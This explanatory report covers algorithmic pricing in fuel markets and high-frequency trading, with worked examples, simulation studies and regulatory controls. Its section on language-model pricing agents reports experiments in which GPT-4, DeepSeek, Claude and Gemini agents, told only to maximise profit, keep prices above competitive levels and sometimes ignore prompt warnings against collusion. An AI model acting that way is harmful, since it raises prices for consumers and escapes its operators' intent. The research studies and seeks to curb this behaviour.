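*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. The experiment varied how much control they kept after adopting it. In one version, they handed over every pricing decision for a whole series of rounds. The paper found only limited evidence that algorithms promoted collusion when people could choose whether to use them. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it.

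The experimenters suggest that this may be a lower bound on the risk, since firms would be keener to adopt an algorithm they believed to be profitable. The result is also a reason to care whether fuel retailers actually check each price. An analyst could keep prices down by often rejecting the software's recommendation and undercutting the station across the road, but approving every recommendation would leave the software's effect on prices unchanged.

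### High margins without learning software

Britain's fuel market shows that competition can be weak for reasons unrelated to machine learning. The CMA's June report found that retailers largely followed "passive pricing", setting prices in line with local competitors instead of using a cost advantage to undercut them. In an August update with the same title, the CMA (2026) went further and expressed concern that passive pricing by most retailers was keeping margins high.

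Auto Express' *No evidence petrol stations are manipulating prices, but profit margins have risen* attributes to the CMA a finding that 10 out of 11 retailers price passively. The CMA's June report does not give that count. It mentions 11 retailers that supplied data and 10 whose margins it could assess, but neither number describes how retailers set prices. "The majority" is therefore a safer description than "10 out of 11".

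A retailer can price passively with a spreadsheet, a phone call or a one-line rule in a pricing program. Even a rule that simple could raise prices in the two-station market to the level that maximises the stations' joint profit. Suppose one station always matches the other's price, and the other knows it. The leader can no longer win customers from the follower by cutting its price, or lose any to it by raising its price. Its best margin is then 15 cents, as it would be for a single owner of both stations. Both stations earn more than before, as long as the follower resists the temptation to undercut.

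Real British retailers don't match each other's prices so exactly. By March 2026 the conflict in the Middle East had pushed up wholesale costs, but the terms on which one retailer bought fuel meant that the increases reached it later than its rivals. It had also received more fuel than rival supermarkets early in the crisis. It first raised its prices along with the others, which increased its margin. In late March it cut petrol and diesel by several pence a litre, and the other retailers did not follow.

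The retailer sold so much fuel that several of its pumps ran dry, and it raised prices again on 28 and 29 March. The two-station market assumes that a station can always supply whatever drivers want to buy, so it leaves out this problem. A real pricing system needs data on how much fuel is in the tanks, and raising a price may be justified just to make the fuel last until the next delivery. The CMA accepted that rivals' failure to respond partly reflected rising costs and worries about stock, but said it would expect a competitive response in calmer conditions.

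Conditions improved in late May and June, when wholesale prices fell. According to the August update, some retailers then gained a cost advantage in diesel but did not immediately pass it on to win customers. The average margin across retailers was 11.2 pence a litre in June, compared with 10.7 pence in 2025. Non-supermarket retailers averaged 12.0 pence in June, and Auto Express puts their 2019 average at 6.8 pence.

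These margins are calculated before deducting wages, business rates and energy costs, which retailers blame for much of the increase since 2019, so profits will have risen by less than margins. The CMA found no evidence that retailers had changed their pricing strategies to take advantage of the crisis. It was concerned that they kept following one another's prices as they had before.

The British evidence is compatible with the German study. The CMA did not compare retailers with and without learning software, so its reports can't show whether such software would make passive pricing better or worse. But they show that high margins and closely aligned prices are poor evidence that a market's software has learned to collude, since people and simple rules can produce both.

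Fuel Finder now covers about 97% of British stations, which should give economists much of the kind of price data that made the German study possible. But it began only in 2026, so it has no data from before adoption for stations that were already using pricing software. Clark and Ershov recommended that competition authorities carry out a census of fuel-pricing software, including who uses which product. The CMA already requires cost and sales data from large retailers and planned a closer review of their pricing strategies for autumn 2026. It could also ask these retailers what pricing software they use and when they started using it.

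## Can pricing systems learn to keep prices high without being told to?

Pricing systems can learn to keep prices high in simulated markets. Researchers have seen several kinds of pricing software settle on prices well above the competitive level when its only instruction was to maximise one firm's profit. They disagree about whether the software had learned to collude tacitly or had learned badly. It is also unclear how far the results apply to real markets, where firms use other software and conditions keep changing.

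### Why cutting the price may not pay

In the two-station market, a station that cuts its margin from the joint-profit level of 15 cents to 11.25 earns €506.25 that day instead of €450, as long as the other stays at 15. If the other station then drops to the competitive margin of 10 cents and the first follows, each earns €400 a day.

The cut brought in an extra €56.25, and the price war costs €50 a day compared with staying at 15 cents. The station that cut its price is still €6.25 ahead after one day of the war, but €43.75 behind after two. An owner who expects the war to last at least two days will therefore leave the price alone, without having spoken to the owner across the road.

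A faster rival makes a price cut even less attractive. If the other station answers within an hour, the cut gains only about €2.34, and the price war then erases that gain in just over an hour. A short price war also costs the station that starts it little, which makes the threat easier to believe.

This doesn't explain how both stations reached 15 cents. Each would have to guess which of many high prices the other was aiming for, and how the other would respond to a price cut. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) cites economists who doubt that rivals can solve this problem without communicating illegally. Reinforcement learning might solve it, because the software might find both the high price and the response to cuts by trial and error.

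### How Q-learning reaches a high price

After each round, a Q-learning system changes one entry in its table of estimated future profits, the one in the row for the state it was in and the column for the price it charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next state's row).

The learning rate, α, determines how far one round's result moves the estimate. The discount factor, δ, is what a euro in the next round is worth now. If a round is a day and δ is 0.95, €450 a day for ever is worth 450 ÷ 0.05, or €9,000.

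Suppose both stations charged 15 cents yesterday, and one station's table puts the value of staying at 15 and the value of cutting to 11 at €9,000 each. The system tries 11 cents and earns €506. The market is now in a different state, with one station at 11 and the other at 15, and the highest entry in that row is €8,900. That is roughly what two days at €400 followed by a return to €450 would be worth. If α is 0.15, the entry for cutting becomes

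0.85 × 9,000 + 0.15 × (506 + 0.95 × 8,900) = €8,994.

The entry for staying is still €9,000, so the next time both stations are at 15 cents, the system will stay there unless it is experimenting. One number in its table fell by €6, without anyone telling the system about price wars.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such systems compete in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the joint-profit price. Each stored only the last pair of prices, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The systems could not communicate and had no information about demand. They chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session normally ended when neither system's top-rated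 price for any pair of previous prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

They measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint profit. If the two stations earn €440 a day each, it is (440 − 400) ÷ (450 − 400), or 0.8. They can earn that much with a margin of about 12.8 cents, only a little over halfway from 10 to 15. Profit changes slowly near its peak, so an index close to 1 (full collusion) can make prices look higher than they are.

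Calvano and colleagues found average profit gains between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings they tried. In the settings they studied most closely, the gain was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It fell below 0.6 when one firm kept entering and leaving the market at random.

High profits alone don't establish collusion, so once prices had settled, the economists also forced one system to cut its price for a single round and then let both systems respond. The other system cut its own price in the next round, and prices usually returned to where they had started after five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other system cut its price to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of 1.47. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total discounted profit of the system that made it.

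Other experiments removed or weakened two conditions that collusion needs, memory of past prices and enough weight on future profits. Systems with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and they earned little more than the competitive profit. When the systems gave much less weight to future profits, with the discount factor δ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16.

Klein's version of the experiment is more realistic for fuel because petrol stations rarely change their prices at the same instant. His systems took turns setting prices, and each responded only to its rival's current price. In 667 of 1,000 runs with seven possible prices, profits ended above his competitive benchmark and neither system could have earned more by changing only its own strategy. In 241 of those runs, the systems reached the price that maximised their joint profit.

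With 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended that way. Prices fell in small steps until one system raised its price sharply, and then the cycle repeated. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, although the same system always raised its price first and usually earned less than its rival. Many real petrol markets have similar cycles. A driver in such a market would see prices fall most of the time but still pay more on average than under competitive pricing.

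Firms' costs never change in Klein's model. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* adds random costs and finds that profits still exceed the competitive level, but price wars become the only possible pattern when costs are uncertain enough.

### Collusion or bad learning?

Q-learning is too slow for any retailer to tolerate. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the two systems needed an average of 850,000 rounds to learn, which would take 97 years at a petrol station that changed its price every hour. In the settings they studied most closely, a system would still be choosing about two prices in three at random after 100,000 rounds, or more than 11 years of hourly changes.

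The economists reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. To test the second idea, they paired trained systems with new opponents. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a system had learned applied only to its old opponent. The gain then recovered almost fully in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes another experiment, in which collusion broke down when the software moved from its training environment to the market.

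Faster algorithms may be a better answer. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithm learned to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. Learning speed matters for interpreting the German fuel study, where margins began to rise about a year after stations adopted the software. A year of hourly price changes is only 8,760 rounds, so that software can't have learned from scratch the way these Q-learners did.

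Most of these experiments also pit an algorithm against a copy of itself, which may make coordination unusually easy. *Algorithmic collusion* describes a Q-learner competing against a faster system that used a neural network instead of a table. The faster system exploited the slower one, and the two did not collude. Smaller differences seem to matter less, since Klein got similar results when his two systems learned at different rates. Two retailers that buy pricing software from the same supplier may well run similar algorithms anyway.

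A price can also stay high because the software stopped testing lower ones too soon. Suppose that, while both stations were still experimenting, one tried an 11-cent margin on a day when the other tried 5 cents. It earned only €286, and its table recorded 11 cents as a poor choice. The same margin would have earned €506 against a rival at 15 cents, but software that has stopped experimenting never tests that combination. Both stations might then stay at 15 cents even if neither would have responded to a cut by the other.

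den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined a simpler version of the Calvano experiment with only two possible prices. Their systems did not consistently learn to collude, and many of the high prices they reached did not depend on collusive strategies. They also showed that prices can dip and recover after a forced cut even when the strategies are not collusive, which weakens the main evidence for punishment. Other critics they cite found that prices became competitive when the software also worked out what it would have earned at the prices it didn't charge.

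Bad learning can even lead two systems to exactly the joint-profit price. If neither system takes account of the other's price, and both happen to test the same margins on the same days, each will record sales of 6,000 − 200m litres. Each will then calculate that 15 cents is the best margin, although it would earn more by undercutting the other. Klein describes simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which tests became correlated in this way. Their software used UCB, an algorithm that favours prices that might still turn out to be profitable.

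Most learning algorithms other than Q-learning don't seem to keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard ones, including upper confidence bound (UCB), in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices had reached the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB. When two UCB systems faced each other, prices stayed near the highest allowed.

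Bad learning probably doesn't explain all of Calvano and colleagues' results, though. In about half the sessions they studied most closely, each system was playing the best possible response to the other's strategy. On average, the systems missed only about 0.2% of the profit available to them, so there was no easy gain left from undercutting. Settings with harsher punishments also tended to be more profitable.

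Their comparison with memoryless systems is less convincing. A memoryless system has only 15 entries in its table instead of 3,375, so it tests each one far more often, and its lower prices could result from better learning. The impatient systems had full-sized tables and are a fairer comparison, but the economists acknowledge that changing δ also changes how quickly a system learns. Researchers are still arguing about the punishment mechanism, the subject of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026).

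Drivers pay the same whatever causes a high price, but the cause affects how long the price is likely to last. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every high algorithmic price as collusion. A retailer whose software has missed a profitable price cut has a reason to buy better software, and prices should then fall. If a rival would punish the cut, better software would also keep the price high.

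### High prices without any learning

Unequal speeds can raise prices too, as in Brown and MacKay's model, and both firms may be content with the result. If the slow station in the two-station market sets a margin of m, the fast one replies with 7.5 + 0.25m, and the slow one sells

6,000 − 400m + 200 × (7.5 + 0.25m) = 7,500 − 350m litres.

The slow station loses 350 litres for each extra cent instead of 400, so its best margin is 10.7 cents rather than 10. At that margin it earns about €402 a day, and the fast station earns about €414. Both earn more than they would if they had equally fast software and neither could lead, because each would then go back to a 10-cent margin and €400 a day. According to Klein, firms in Brown and MacKay's model choose unequal speeds, and the two economists found a pattern in online retail prices that is consistent with the model.

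The design of a pricing tool can also raise prices, even when the tool only follows fixed rules. In the dashboard experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, each participant's rule competed with another's for 50 rounds. Any price from 2 to 10 could be an equilibrium, so prices depended heavily on which rules participants picked. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask a language model for advice, and others could choose from ready-made rules.

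Most of these changes raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, and advice from the language model did not raise them further. People mainly started from higher prices and chose more cooperative rules. A supplier of pricing software may have an incentive to encourage this, because customers who avoid price wars earn more and keep paying their subscriptions. An online marketplace that takes a commission on each sale has a similar incentive.

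### What happens when language models set the price?

The objection about training time is much weaker for language models. Developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text, including economics textbooks, so a firm can give one a goal and some sales figures and ask it for a price straight away.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the first experiment on collusion between such agents, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. They put two GPT-4 agents in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The agents could see past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. The researchers ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each of two prompts.

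Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. They were higher with the prompt that stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits than with the one that mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. With the first prompt, some runs even went above the joint-profit price. The second prompt gave the agents no new information, so the wording seems to have changed which considerations influenced their pricing.

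The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and had it set prices again. It set significantly higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

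Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs for each prompt, and got a weaker result. With the profit-focused prompt, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive level, but only about 5% ended with prices above the joint-profit level. With the prompt that mentioned sales, the average price was below the competitive level. A retailer could therefore change how its agent competes, perhaps without realising it, by rewriting a sentence or two of the prompt.

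### When the agents differ

Real competitors may give their agents different goals, data or models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these one at a time, using versions of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by prompting it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
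|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
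| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices were lower when the agents differed in goals, data or type of algorithm, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. Prices did not fall steadily as agents were added, and were higher with three than with two.

Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent high prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave four sellers the same instructions and varied which model ran each seller. The models were cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or minimal. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds.

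When one model ran all four sellers, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers had no gain, but only because their prices drifted above the joint-profit level and drove customers away, so a profit gain near zero doesn't rule out very high prices. Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Adding Gemini tended to make a market more collusive and adding Claude tended to make it less collusive, although Claude had the highest gain when it competed only against itself.

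The seller that kept prices high often earned less than a rival. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to open at the highest price, and its rivals took its customers by charging slightly less. The same thing can happen in the two-station market. If one station stays at 15 cents and the other settles at 14, the first earns €420 a day and the second €476. The first station still earns more than the €400 it would make in a price war.

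The results of Keppo and Lee are easier to reconcile if the agents' goals and information matter most. Lee's sellers all had the same goal and the same kind of information, whichever company's model they used. Bichler and colleagues also found that how a firm sets up its agent matters. Agents that set a new price every round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that read a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A competition authority that looked only at the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

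### Can firms or regulators prevent it?

Telling an agent not to collude may not be enough to stop it. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. The experiment had 90 runs under each set of rules. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of a warning may depend on the model and the wording.

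Changing what the agents earn worked better. Garra deducted expected damages from their profits, based on their risk of being caught by an authority and how much they had overcharged. This brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the profit-focused prompt. In the two-station market, each station at 15 cents overcharges its drivers by €150 a day, or 5 cents on each of 3,000 litres. If it has a 20% chance of paying three times that amount, the expected damages are €90 a day. The station then earns €360 on average, less than the €400 it could earn at the competitive price.

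Garra's most effective measure was adding another seller that competed for customers, which pushed prices below the market's competitive benchmark. This may be hard to copy in practice, because a new petrol station needs land, planning permission and customers.

### From simulated markets to real ones

These experiments can show that a particular piece of software can keep prices high in a particular market, but not how common this is. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in commercial pricing, and the language-model experiments don't measure how many retailers let a model choose their prices. Developers also replace their models often, so the profit gain for one version may not apply to the next.

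Most of the simulated markets are also much more stable than real ones. When a petrol station cuts its price, a rival across the road can't be sure whether the station is trying to win customers, has received a cheaper delivery or has made a mistake. Calvano and colleagues didn't test lasting cost changes that affect only one firm, and they accept that such changes could make collusion harder to sustain. Real managers can also override the software or replace it after a bad month, whereas the simulated firms kept the same software for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

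A competition authority could make its tests more realistic by obtaining a retailer's software and running it in a simulated copy of the retailer's market, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. It could then force one price cut and see how the software responded. To predict what drivers would pay, the authority would also need nearby rivals' software, because the same system can charge very different prices depending on which rival it faces.

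## Who decides when trades take microseconds?

No person approves individual trades in the fastest financial markets. A trading firm's staff choose a strategy, test the program that carries it out, limit how much it can buy or sell, and watch its total positions and profits. The program decides when to trade and at what price. The fastest programs mostly follow simple rules, and firms tend to use machine learning and language models for slower work, such as research, choosing investments and splitting up large orders.

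### The market maker's two prices

Most shares trade through an order book, an exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. A trader adds to the list by sending a limit order, which gives a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept. If the book contains an offer to sell 100 shares at £100.03, and an order arrives to buy 100 at that price or higher, the exchange's computer matches the two at £100.03. The seller asking the lowest price trades first, and if two sellers ask the same price, the earlier order is filled first.

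A market maker is a firm that keeps two orders in the order book, a bid to buy and an ask to sell at a slightly higher price. It earns the difference, called the spread, when it buys at the bid and sells at the ask. But sellers and buyers rarely arrive in equal numbers, so it may accumulate shares and lose money if their price falls.

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, worked out how a market maker should adjust its two prices for this risk. Their first step is to find the reservation price, which is what a share is worth to this particular market maker, given what it already holds:

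r = s − qγσ²(T − t).

Here s is the mid-price, halfway between the market's best bid and best ask. The market maker holds q shares, and q is negative if it has sold shares it doesn't own. Its dislike of risk is γ, the variance of the share price per unit of time is σ², and T − t is the time left until trading ends.

Suppose the mid-price is £100 and the market maker holds 10 shares, with γ = 0.01, σ² = 0.25 and one unit of time left. Then

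r = 100 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 1 = £99.975.

The 2.5p reduction reflects the risk of holding shares. In the model, the risk of holding q shares until the end is equivalent to a cost of ½γσ²(T − t)q², which is 12.5p for 10 shares, about 15.1p for 11 and about 10.1p for 9. Buying an eleventh share therefore adds about 2.6p and selling one removes about 2.4p, and the reservation price falls by the average of the two. If the market maker were 10 shares short, its reservation price would be £100.025, and it would be keener to buy than to sell.

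The second step is to place the bid and ask on either side of the reservation price. The best spread is approximately

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k),

where k measures how quickly trades dry up as a quote moves away from the mid-price. If k is 20, the spread is about 10.2p, so the market maker bids about £99.92 and asks about £100.03. Its ask is now closer to the mid-price than its bid is, and in the model it will sell about 2.7 times as often as it buys until its holding shrinks.

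Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this strategy with one that kept the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the simpler strategy earned more on average, but its results varied more. A firm has to decide how much profit it would give up for steadier results, and it sets γ accordingly. The program can then calculate thousands of quotes without anyone checking them.

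The formula is the foundation of modern market-making models, according to *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019), but it leaves out the minimum price step, the queue of earlier orders at the same price, order sizes and exchange fees. A firm can also add hard limits on its holding. In the version that *Logarithmic regret in the ergodic Avellaneda-Stoikov market making model* (2024) examines, the market maker stops bidding at its maximum holding and stops offering shares at its minimum.

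### How a rival picks off a stale quote

The model also assumes that the market maker can update its quotes continuously at no cost. In reality, an update takes time to reach the exchange, and rivals can trade at the old price in the meantime.

Suppose the market maker is offering 100 shares at £100.03 when share-index futures jump in Chicago, and the share is now worth £100.05. The quote is stale, and anyone who buys the shares before the market maker cancels its offer gains 2p a share, or £2 in total. Because every fast firm saw the same jump in Chicago, the buyer needs no special knowledge but must reach the exchange first.

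Exchanges process messages one at a time, so there is a winner even if every firm reacts equally fast. If four rivals as fast as the market maker try to buy the shares, the market maker cancels its offer first in only one race out of five. It then loses an average of £1.60 per race, which it has to recover by charging everyone else a wider spread.

The prize for each race is tiny, but races are frequent enough to justify heavy spending on speed. Firms pay for microwave links between cities, cables across oceans, space next to an exchange's computers, and hardware that runs a trading program faster than ordinary software can.

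### What the races cost investors

Aquilina and colleagues measured these races using 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering shares in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade at, or cancel, the same quote, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it.

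The winner of a race beat the first loser by an average of 79 microseconds (millionths of a second). For a typical share in the FTSE 100, the races took up 0.043 seconds a day in total but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. In roughly 4% of races, the winning message reached the edge of the exchange's network slightly after a losing one, and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

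Six firms won 82% of the races. They were also usually the losers, because they were mostly racing each other. About 90% of races ended with someone taking the stale quote and 10% with a successful cancellation. The six firms did about 80% of the taking in races but supplied only about 42% of the quotes taken, so on balance they were taking stale quotes from slower firms.

The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. Spread over all trading outside races, the winners' profits came to 0.53 basis points (0.0053%). An investor who buys £10,000 of shares would pay about 53p, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion a year would pay about £53,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races, for example with batch auctions, would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

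They put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion in the world's stock markets. The world figure is much less certain, because it applies the results of nine weeks on one exchange to markets everywhere. That estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion when they changed how close together two messages had to be to count as a race. The data are also more than ten years old, and the firms will have become faster since.

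Despite these costs, Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, made trading cheaper. They object specifically to firms being able to profit from acting a few microseconds faster on news that everyone has.

### What the staff decide

The staff do most of their work before the program trades. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered 10 firms that trade with their own money. Most kept a full inventory of their algorithms, and many recorded what each one was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and in which markets. Many required several departments to approve a new algorithm, tested it in a simulated market (sometimes with data from past periods of stress) and introduced it slowly. Some sent small pilot trades to the real market and examined them closely before allowing more.

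Once the program is running, people watch for warnings and track totals such as its position, its profit so far and the number of orders it has sent. They are "on the loop", supervising the strategy as a whole, but take no part in individual orders.

Hard limits restrict what a trading program can do before anyone can react. Suppose a faulty program buys 100 shares every millisecond. It will have bought 25,000 shares if a trader reacts to the first warning within a quarter of a second, and six million if the trader takes a minute to work out what is wrong. A limit of 10,000 shares would stop it automatically after a tenth of a second.

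### The controls that the law requires

The United States requires firms to have these limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, or that let customers do so through them. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

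The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so it can't let a fast customer run its own checks to save a few microseconds. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, adds that this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls. People who design or significantly change trading algorithms have to register with FINRA.

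The European Union's rules are more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems with enough capacity, appropriate limits and protection against mistaken orders, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*. A technical standard, RTS 6, puts this into practice by requiring firms to apply five kinds of limit before an order reaches the exchange. The examples here are invented.

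| Limit | Example of what it would block |
|---|---|
| Price collar | A bid of £150 for a share that trades at £100 |
| Maximum order value | A £50 million order from a strategy that usually trades £50,000 at a time |
| Maximum order volume | An order for 1,000,000 shares that should have been for 1,000 |
| Maximum number of messages | A flood of orders and cancellations from a program stuck in a loop |
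| Limit on repeated execution | A strategy that starts again each time it finishes |

A limit on single orders isn't enough if software splits large orders into small ones. Suppose a trader means to buy 100,000 shares but types 1,000,000, and the software divides this into 2,000 orders of 500 shares. Each would pass a 5,000-share limit. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tells firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to the pieces, and to keep a running total in case the software doesn't stop.

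ESMA also distinguishes between soft blocks, which warn the trader but let them send the order anyway, and hard blocks, which stop the order. The trader can't remove a hard block alone or get round it by splitting the order. Changing it requires a review that involves the risk and compliance staff. EU firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too.

RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring of trading by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader. Firms must also have a kill function that immediately cancels their unfilled orders. Even then, a firm may be left with a large position that it has to sell at a loss.

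Firms must test an algorithm before using it and after every material change. They must also check that their systems can handle twice the peak message and trade volumes of the previous six months. Each year they must assess their own compliance and write a validation report. The risk function leads this work, and senior management approves it.

Having a person approve orders doesn't exempt a firm from any of this. ESMA counts an order as algorithmic trading if software determines its price, quantity or timing, even if a trader has to authorise it first. Software that only identifies investment opportunities doesn't count, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

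### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Firms seem better at installing limits than at understanding and testing their software. The FCA found that all 10 firms in its review had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many, an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm's server.

The FCA also found that some firms tested algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions, and that some had no formal testing procedures. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders who used them. Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some didn't have a good understanding of how the suppliers had developed the software. In a few cases it was unclear who was responsible for the limits.

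In response to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA said it had required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). Ten firms are too few to represent the whole industry, and the FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, which are only indirect evidence that a limit will work when trading goes wrong.

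ESMA drew similar conclusions from a 2024 check with national regulators, which followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had built limits into their trading, but they set and managed them in very different ways, and not always robustly. ESMA responded with the 2026 briefing. It isn't binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

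One of its more useful requests is that firms record how often each limit blocks an order. A limit that never blocks anything may be far too loose, and traders will be tempted to seek a higher limit if the current one blocks fifty good orders a day. A list of a firm's limits would not show either problem.

### Where machine learning and language models fit in

A language model is far too slow for a speed race, which lasts 79 microseconds on average. A one-second answer takes longer than 12,000 such races combined. The model could still read an annual report, compare it with last year's and suggest to a fund manager that the shares are overpriced. This work doesn't need microsecond speed, because other investors are unlikely to reach the same conclusion that quickly.

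Order execution falls between these extremes. Once a fund manager has decided to buy 500,000 shares, an execution algorithm might spread the purchase over a day to avoid driving up the price, using forecasts of trading volume to help decide how much to buy each hour. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that the SEC has approved an order type based on reinforcement learning for the Nasdaq exchange, and that leading hedge funds are using more AI in trading.

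The slow and fast programs can also work together. ESMA reports that some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without a person in between. A simple program may therefore place a firm's orders while a much less predictable one determines what the firm buys. ESMA expects firms to account for such signals when setting their limits.

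Learning software also makes it harder to say when a firm has to test again. Retraining a model can be a material change, which requires new tests. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can also add up to a material change, even if none of them triggers a test on its own. A firm that compares today's version only with yesterday's might never notice. One solution is to compare each version with the last fully tested one.

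ESMA says firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but CMS points out that this may not be possible with many AI tools. The EU's AI Act doesn't add much for now because it does not class trading as a high-risk use, though the list of such uses is open to review every year.

### Learning traders that hold back

Supervisors mostly worry about software that trades too much. Dou and colleagues found that learning software may also trade too little, because traders with the same information can earn more by trading less.

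Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at £100 is worth £100.90, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10p. If each buys the number of shares that maximises its own profit given the other's purchases, each buys 3,000, the price rises to £100.60 and each makes £900. If each buys only 2,250, the price rises to £100.45 and each makes £1,012.50. Either could then make about £1,139 by buying 3,375 shares while the other still buys 2,250. The traders face the same temptation as the owners of the two petrol stations.

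Dou and colleagues simulated a richer version of this market, in which several informed traders compete repeatedly, each time for a new asset. Other investors buy and sell at random, and a third group buys when the price looks low and sells when it looks high, without following the news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the orders. The informed traders are Q-learning programs. Each remembers the last price and the last asset's true value, and receives the new asset's value before choosing how much to trade. The programs can't communicate, and each learns only from its own profits.

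Under a wide range of conditions, they came to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and made higher profits.

In markets with little random trading and many of the investors who ignore news, the programs responded to each other through the price. At first they all placed large orders, which had been profitable while they were all experimenting. These orders pushed prices close to the true value, and the programs' profits shrank. The programs then learned that smaller orders earned more after a round with only a moderate price move. Small orders kept price moves moderate, so the pattern continued. After a big price move, they all went back to large orders for a while, which reduced the profits of any program that had tried to gain more by ordering too much.

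This doesn't work when there is a lot of random trading. In the two-trader example, a trader who breaks ranks buys 1,125 extra shares. If random traders often buy that many, the other trader can't tell from the price whether anyone has broken ranks.

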